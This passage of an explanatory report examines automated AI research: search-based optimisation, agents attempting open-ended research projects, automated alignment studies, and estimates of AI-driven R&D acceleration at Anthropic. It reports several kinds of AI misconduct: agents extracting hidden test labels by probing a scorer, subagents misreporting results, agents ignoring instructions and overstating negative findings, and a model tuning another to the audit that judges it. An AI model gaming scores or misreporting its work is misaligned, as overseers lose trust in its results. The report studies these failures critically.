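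The last problem is especially serious for companies training large models. Searches require many experiments, so they use small models to limit computing power, and some improvements shrink or disappear as models grow. A higher learning rate might help a small model but make a large one unstable. Or a change might save 8% of the computing power in a small model, with the saving halving each time the model gets ten times larger. In a model 1,000 times larger, it would save 1%, which may not be worth the risk of adopting it. Researchers can guard against this by testing promising changes at several sizes and watching the trend, but tests on large models take too much computing power to run thousands of times.

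Not every gain carries this risk. A better kernel does the same calculation in less time, so engineers can test it at the sizes the real model uses. Changes to how a model learns are much harder to trust, and any large jump in algorithmic progress would probably require some of them.

### New methods and tuning

Pelleriti and colleagues studied where the gains in these searches came from. They used an AI judge to sort every change into nine types and checked a sample of its labels against human labels. The most common type was adjusting numbers in the program. Changes to a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high.

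The researchers then took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and applied Bayesian optimisation, an established method for tuning numbers automatically. It needs no language model once somebody has listed the numbers to tune. With only 24 trials per program, the tuned version equalled or beat the best program from the full search in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one case the search had reached 0.521 and tuning alone reached 0.886. So the language model often found a useful structure early and then spent the rest of the run tuning numbers, which older software does better. This evidence covers mathematics and coding contests, so the result may not hold for model training, and the models were weaker than today's best.

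The gains in this section mostly fall at the modest end of the scale:

| Gain | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels at Google and Meta | Tuning | The same calculation, divided up differently |
| Anthropic's 52x | Probably tuning and standard engineering | The task is to run given training code faster |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's new tools | Recombination | Human engineers already build such tools for agents |
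| AIDE²'s search strategy | Recombination | It relies on a rule for dividing up attempts that dates from 2002 |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | New method | It improved on the best known procedure for its case |

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying grids of numbers shows that a new discovery may have little practical value. Multiplying two four-by-four grids takes 49 multiplications with a procedure published in 1969. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, and Google DeepMind says that nothing better than the 1969 procedure was known for that case. This is a real mathematical discovery, but it saves about 2% of the multiplications in one special case, while tuning the Gemini kernel made it 23% faster.

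Chen and colleagues mention a more ambitious search, POISE, which looks for new reinforcement-learning algorithms for training language models. If the algorithms it finds also work in large models, they would be new methods within the current approach.

Automated search would have more trouble finding a replacement for the current approach. Engineers have tuned transformers for years, so a rival design would probably score worse in its first ten-minute runs, however good it might eventually become. A search that keeps only whatever scores better would discard it. Keeping an archive of past designs would give it a better chance of surviving, but a person or system would still have to judge that a low-scoring design deserved years of work.

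## How AI agents perform at open-ended research

Open-ended research has no automatic score to help a researcher choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, or recognise that a direction has failed. These decisions affect one another. A badly designed test can make a good hypothesis look false, and a researcher who then drops it will probably never discover the mistake.

### Two unpublished questions

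In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents whole projects of this kind. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

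For one question, the agent had to find out whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", a stable pattern of behaviour that resembles a personality, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patients' records. When new data differ from the examples these models were given, their accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this, ignore harmless changes in the data, and use a feature specific to this kind of model.

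Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had five days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for chips, and a computer with full web access. The agents could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People gave no advice about the research itself, but they fixed a software bug, added a sixth day, and asked for clearer rewrites of both papers.

The authors rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

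The agents' engineering was much better than their papers. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. The agents were also honest. Although subagents misreported results five times, the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

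### Giving up too early

The agents' problems began when they tested their hypotheses. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when a quick trial of the first method gave some basic positive results. The alarm agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, using small tests on data it had altered. It didn't try any other approaches, although it had more than 100 hours left.

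Instead, the agent wrote a paper arguing that the inner workings of these models offer no useful warning signal. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, so its experiments were probably right. But a few failures can't show that no signal exists. The agent recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and only 0.60 on real ones.

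The persona agent had more trouble deciding what would count as evidence. It picked five traits, including cheerful and formal, trained models on text typical of each, then measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the original authors, pointed out that this may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper about its behaviour has changed.

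AI reviewers told the agents about many of these problems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it objected, as Africa later did, that the traits were hand-picked. But it listed the fatal objections alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded to most of them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

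The agents also left most of their money unspent. Of their $3,000 budgets, the persona agent used $1,130 and the alarm agent $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents had already spent days polishing a direction that wasn't working, which matters more than the unused hours. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human writing have little sense of how much they can do in an hour, since they can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

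The agents also increasingly ignored their instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### The second model and the study's limits

The harness, rather than the model, might be to blame for a poor result like this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. That left little for testing its best candidate properly, though nearly 100 hours remained. It did find a real dataset with shifted data, which the first agent had mostly done without. But its experiments were still too small, and it ended with another negative finding and no new contribution.

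Two questions are a very small sample of AI research. The graders were among the study's authors, knew that an AI had written the papers, and knew their own solution, which they may have preferred. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that RSI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The agents had to write a paper and had no way to report that they had found nothing, which may have led them to overstate negative results. Companies have since released stronger models.

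These are good reasons not to read much into the exact scores. A blind reviewer might have been kinder about the persona paper. But concluding that no signal exists after trying six is a mistake whoever is grading, and the agents' own reviewers disliked the papers too. The collaborators had not expected much either, with a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance.

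### A paper that passed a workshop's review

A better-known result comes from the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI developed with university researchers. It proposes ideas within a given area, discards any that look too much like published work, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that they submitted three of the system's papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

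One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

This was a real achievement for a system using models from early 2025, but "AI paper passes peer review" makes it sound larger than it was. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Sakana AI reports that the paper outscored 55% of the human-written ones, which makes it roughly average. Nobody edited the papers, but people chose the most promising ideas, experiments and drafts along the way, so the one-in-three success rate covers only the papers they selected.

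Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. This is consistent with the rejections in the shadow evaluations, where the graders applied that higher standard. The workshop was also looking for interesting negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. An agent whose hypotheses have all failed would therefore have a better chance of acceptance there than at NeurIPS.

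### Alignment research with a score

The strongest favourable evidence comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents a version of the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team studied in 2023, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two the training recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

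If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, the training has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data the agents had not used in their search, although another leading method failed on coding.

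The 0.97 figure should be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, and some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. People also contributed more than the comparison suggests. The agents did much better when people gave each one a different, rather vague direction to start from, because without these directions they soon converged on the same few ideas.

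In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (flattering users by agreeing with them) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model. Each method had about 30 minutes of computing time on one chip.

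A program measured what share of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

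The best methods reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. The improvements held on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Ordinary runs on sycophancy closed roughly a quarter of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human idea. However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the best method works. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but as evidence that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't,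 which people could then refine.

A second finding, more relevant to research judgement, is that agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from the researchers' ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs of each kind. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, but the agents in Chen and colleagues' later study used a newer model and began by surveying the literature. Either difference might explain why they needed less direction.

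Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to RSI. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced training data that brought the early version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The true gap may be wider, because Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit. Sonnet 5 also improved only the model's behaviour, not its ability to do research.

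### Why the results differ

| Project | What people specified | Feedback during the work | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NeurIPS questions | The question | AI reviews of drafts | The original authors | Both rejected |
| The AI Scientist | A workshop theme | Its own experiments, plus human selection | Blind workshop reviewers | One of three above the threshold |
| Weak model training a stronger one | The problem, the data and the score | A score for every submission | An automatic score | 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers |
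| Ten alignment failures | The failure, the benchmarks and the rules | A score for every method | A hidden benchmark and automated audits | Ahead of the best human idea on seven of seven |

The model can't be the main explanation for the different results, because Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both the rejected papers and the ten alignment failures. The agents' software differed, and five agents sharing results have an advantage over one. But the clearest difference is that in Anthropic's studies, people had already decided what would count as success.

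The alarm question shows how much work that decision involves. People could have turned most of the question into a scored task by collecting many datasets with real changes, recording where accuracy fell, and grading each alarm on how well it distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. An agent could probably have tried hundreds of alarms in six days. The agent in the shadow evaluation had to build its own test. It built a poor one from artificial changes, then relied on it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting.

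Who judges the work also matters. A program can confirm that an alarm scores 0.76, but a reader has to notice that the alarm is an old method under a new description, or that the paper's main conclusion doesn't follow from its experiments. The agent's AI reviewer raised much the same objections as Nguyen but called the paper a weak reject, while Nguyen gave it the lowest possible score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment includes important tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither agents nor people, even specialists, would detect, even if no agent is attempting sabotage. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

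### Can models learn research judgement?

AI researchers disagreed about this before most of these studies appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data. A scientist at a frontier company said that once a model can reliably rank its own answers, people's time stops being the constraint.

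In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Some acknowledged that believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view.

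There is a fairly good case that training will close much of the gap. Several of the agents' failures, such as forgetting instructions and managing budgets badly, seem to come from a lack of practice at long projects. More reasoning already helps. In trial runs of the shadow evaluations, agents without it produced papers too poor to send to the authors. Papers by the AI Scientist have also received steadily better ratings with newer models, though from an automated reviewer. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. But that is an average over many kinds of work, and OpenAI still lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses.

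Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste. If taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, trying enough different directions might replace it. This works when an attempt takes half an hour and a program picks the winner, but when each attempt takes days and there is no score to rank the results, someone with taste has to choose among them.

The obvious way to teach judgement is to let agents practise on whole projects and reward the good projects. Running the agents would be cheap. Model calls cost about $1,200 in each shadow evaluation, so a thousand projects would cost about $1.2 million, plus chips. Grading is harder, because if an expert needed two days per paper, a thousand papers would take about nine working years. Companies would therefore want AI judges.

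It isn't clear that those judges are good enough. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer that matched human reviewers on a balanced measure of accuracy but made different mistakes. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from an earlier NeurIPS experiment, was 17%, although they also rejected about half of the good papers. If 10 out of every 100 papers by an agent deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of those and 47 of the other 90, so training on its decisions would mostly reward bad work.

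The stricter reviewers in the shadow evaluations may be an improvement, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether those reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. Human decisions are also an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

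Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast experimental results, which are a better training signal than reviewers' opinions. Automated research also provides a record of every failed attempt, which people rarely publish. A model trained this way might learn which experiments are likely to succeed and when to stop one early. It would learn less about which questions are worth answering, because an experiment's result doesn't show whether anyone needed it.

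Two tests suggest that stronger models alone won't close the gap. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' software after the trial runs, and it repeated the agents' mistake of making broad changes based on a single example. They also cite a test by Epoch AI, a research institute, in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, keeping notes on what they had learned, and did not improve. Neither test involved models trained specifically for research judgement, so the results are evidence about today's models and not about a permanent limit.

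AI agents will probably acquire the skills needed for open-ended research at different times. Budgeting time and following instructions should improve first, since companies can check them automatically. Abandoning a failed direction is harder to train, but it still produces visible results within days. Judging which questions matter may take much longer to improve, because it can take years to learn whether a judgment was right, and experts disagree in the meantime.

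RSI may not require all of these. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-specified scores. If most progress comes from small measurable improvements, companies could make much of that progress by having people choose the questions and build the tests while agents do the rest. People would then do the work that agents have so far done worst, and much more of it than they do now, because hundreds of agents would need good tests to work on.

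## How much AI has sped up progress inside the companies

AI agents do their best research when people set the question and build the test, and this is mostly how AI companies use them. The companies publish figures that seem to show how much it helps, but people often confuse four different measures:

- *Share of code written by AI* is the fraction of a company's new code that came from a model.
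- *Uplift* is how many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it.
- *Project speed* is how many times faster a piece of research gets from question to result.
- *Acceleration* is how many times faster the company's models improve now than in an earlier period.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days and, as in the earlier calculation, coding took 40% of that time. If AI now writes 90% of the code and makes coding 12 times faster, the project takes about 63 days, which is 1.58 times as fast. This calculation doesn't use the 90% figure. If checking the code took people as long as writing it once did, the project would take as long as before, even though AI wrote 90% of the code.

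Faster projects don't guarantee that models improve faster either, since each project may yield less once the team has found the easy improvements.

Uplift and acceleration also have different baselines. Uplift compares what people do today with what they could do today without AI, whereas acceleration compares this year with an earlier one. Capabilities can therefore accelerate for reasons other than AI helping researchers. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four capability measures it examined. People had worked out how to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these models seemed to be the cause. They brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

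### The companies' own figures

The best-known figure is Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure doesn't account for the time staff spent telling Claude what to write, or checking and fixing the result.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" suggests more independence than Claude had, because people still supervised the work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of each task Claude had done. If those models applied the same standard in both months, the increase is remarkable. But 26% is a share of the work, and a company could reach it whether its research went twice as fast or no faster.

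OpenAI's published data show that people had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The benefit depends on how long that help took, which this figure doesn't measure. Half an hour of help with an eight-hour task would leave most of the benefit, while six hours would leave very little.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Faster coding alone could not produce that increase in the 100-day example above. Each project in the example needs a fixed amount of code, so even a team that coded instantly would finish only 1.67 times as many projects and therefore write only 1.67 times as much code. Anthropic's researchers are therefore probably writing far more code for each project, and the value of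 the increase depends on how useful the extra code is.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate this in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. He began by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. His simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

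research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β, which Kwa sets at one half, is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, the uplift, meaning the factor by which research output rises, is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree. Kwa tried other assumptions by varying σ, the elasticity of substitution. The higher σ is, the more easily code can replace thinking and experiments. If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of both.

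| σ | How much faster AI must have made coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to other work. AI must then have made coding more than 20 times faster for code output to have risen eightfold, and this frees a great deal of time. If σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the eightfold rise.

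The close agreement is partly luck, as the title of Kwa's note suggests. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ changes the logarithm of the uplift in proportion to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, where *M* is the increase in code output. This is zero when *M* equals e², about 7.39, and Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding (β = 0.3), and 4.29 if they spent 70% (β = 0.7). Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and he says he is substantially uncertain about it.

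The new code may also be worth less than the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most, and when Kwa adjusts for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI can also write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Applying it to Anthropic would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Researchers may even ask for code they barely need. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool they would not have written by hand, which diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

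Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree with him. (Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.)

An uplift of 2.5 for researchers would not make Anthropic's research 2.5 times faster, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of R&D = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

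With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes R&D about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa thinks this is probably why Anthropic could say in April that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a doubling, even if its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

### Why people misjudge their own uplift

Companies also ask their staff how much more they get done with AI. Anthropic's researchers reported a median uplift of 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 with its successor Mythos, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12. This was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

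Taken literally, these claims are extraordinary. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with an uplift of 4, Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff could do everything four times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. Greenblatt estimated the true figure at about 1.6, and Todd calculated that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 12 would make Anthropic's R&D almost four times as fast without any extra chips.

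METR's trial from early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust such answers. METR let open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. Kwa recounts that the developers believed AI had reduced the time their tasks took by about 20%, when it had actually increased it by about 20%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, and Kwa attributes part of the effect to developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The trial still matters because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. Better models don't obviously make people better at judging how long a job would have taken without AI.

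Estimates of the speedup can be too high partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an agent helps a researcher build a dashboard in one hour instead of two working days. The researcher might report a sixteenfold gain. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as three hours of ordinary work, the real gain is threefold, and if nobody looks at it, there is no gain.

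METR could not settle the matter by repeating the trial with newer models. According to Kwa, developers now dislike working without AI so much that a randomised trial is no longer practical. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks it helps with most, the trial will underestimate the gain. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it has become more useful, but weaker evidence than it seems, since developers in the earlier trial also thought AI was helping them.

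In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These are self-reports, and METR gives tentative reasons to think they are too high. But the difference between the answers suggests that anyone surveying staff about AI should ask about value, because asking about speed makes the gains look larger.

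Records of what people do with AI might be more reliable than their memories. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether transcripts could put an upper limit on the speedup from AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough study of acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

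The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR's team met often with the two Anthropic researchers it believes know most about measuring acceleration. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither the free access nor the job offer is ideal, but METR disclosed both.

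METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the project's staff held this view. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are a little less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

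### How the benchmark estimate works

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 between the new rate and the old one means that scores now rise as much in one year as they used to in nearly two.

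| Analysis | Growth rate after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| METR's alternative choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's estimate, without METR's newest data | 1.7x |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. Suppose one model solves half the tasks in a benchmark and the next solves 80%. If the additional tasks were only slightly harder, the improvement was small, but if they were much harder, it was large. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranges from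 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling). Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out either end of the range.

Anthropic had published its figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, and they help show whether Mythos was a single step up or progress has become faster. If it was a single step, later models would fall on a line parallel to the old trend. If progress has become faster, they should keep rising above that line. The unreleased models make a lasting change look more plausible, though Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the public models could still make a case for a single step.

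The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is a good reason for caution in applying the 1.9 to the whole industry. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Todd had noted in the spring that Anthropic used to lag on the index and might simply have caught up. A company catching up with its rivals improves unusually fast for a while, even if the rivals don't speed up.

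Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program or a language model can mark. METR is less sure about tasks whose success is harder to define, which Chan and Huamani's press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, calls "messy". In an earlier METR study, recent AI agents fixed real software problems well enough to pass the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those fixes. A model's score on the index can therefore rise faster than its usefulness. But METR says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

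### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR, which saw Anthropic's training-compute data, is confident that an unusually large increase in training compute does not explain the acceleration. In the spring, Todd thought that such an increase, which Anthropic could not keep repeating, might have put Mythos ahead of the trend.

METR claims that training compute did not start growing faster, not that it contributed little. If Anthropic tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, the extra compute would produce a lot of progress in both periods, but about the same amount in each, so it could not explain why the later period went faster. Other resources could still have contributed to the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and more chips for experiments might also have made a difference.

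METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution is much smaller. The guess applies only to the current rate, because METR thinks other factors played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

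Most of the evidence METR can discuss publicly is indirect. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and staff report large gains from AI. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but many levels of uplift would be consistent with a doubling. METR treats the polls behind the figure of 12 as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, by adding emoji reactions to Slack messages. Anthropic's researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

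The interviews do suggest how AI could be speeding up progress. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that coding up an idea could take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, whereas people now test far more ideas with AI's help. The 100-day example doesn't include this gain. How much it helps depends on whether the extra experiments are good and whether there are enough chips to run them.

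Almost all of this speedup comes from AI assisting human researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, though researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace while people were still in charge of the research, so a large acceleration neither requires an automated researcher nor shows that one exists.

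METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. It could be too low if METR has given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, or to the effect of automating more research tasks. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if the causes include more non-AI factors than METR realised. In addition, the best models already solve most of the tasks in many of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks on which a better model could show improvement.

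### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said its reason was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what it could not discuss. It adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit all the evidence together.

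Anthropic's reason is plausible, and anyone who worries about AI advancing too quickly has cause to want such details kept secret. But the same secrecy would suit a company that wanted to look impressive just before selling shares, and outsiders can't tell from the missing details which motive is behind it.

So readers have to decide how far to trust METR. The public benchmark analysis gives a wide range that nearly includes no acceleration, and METR's narrower conclusion depends partly on evidence readers can't see. It is somewhat reassuring that METR kept control of its conclusions and has openly criticised the redactions, although it says that doing so could lose it access to companies in future. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

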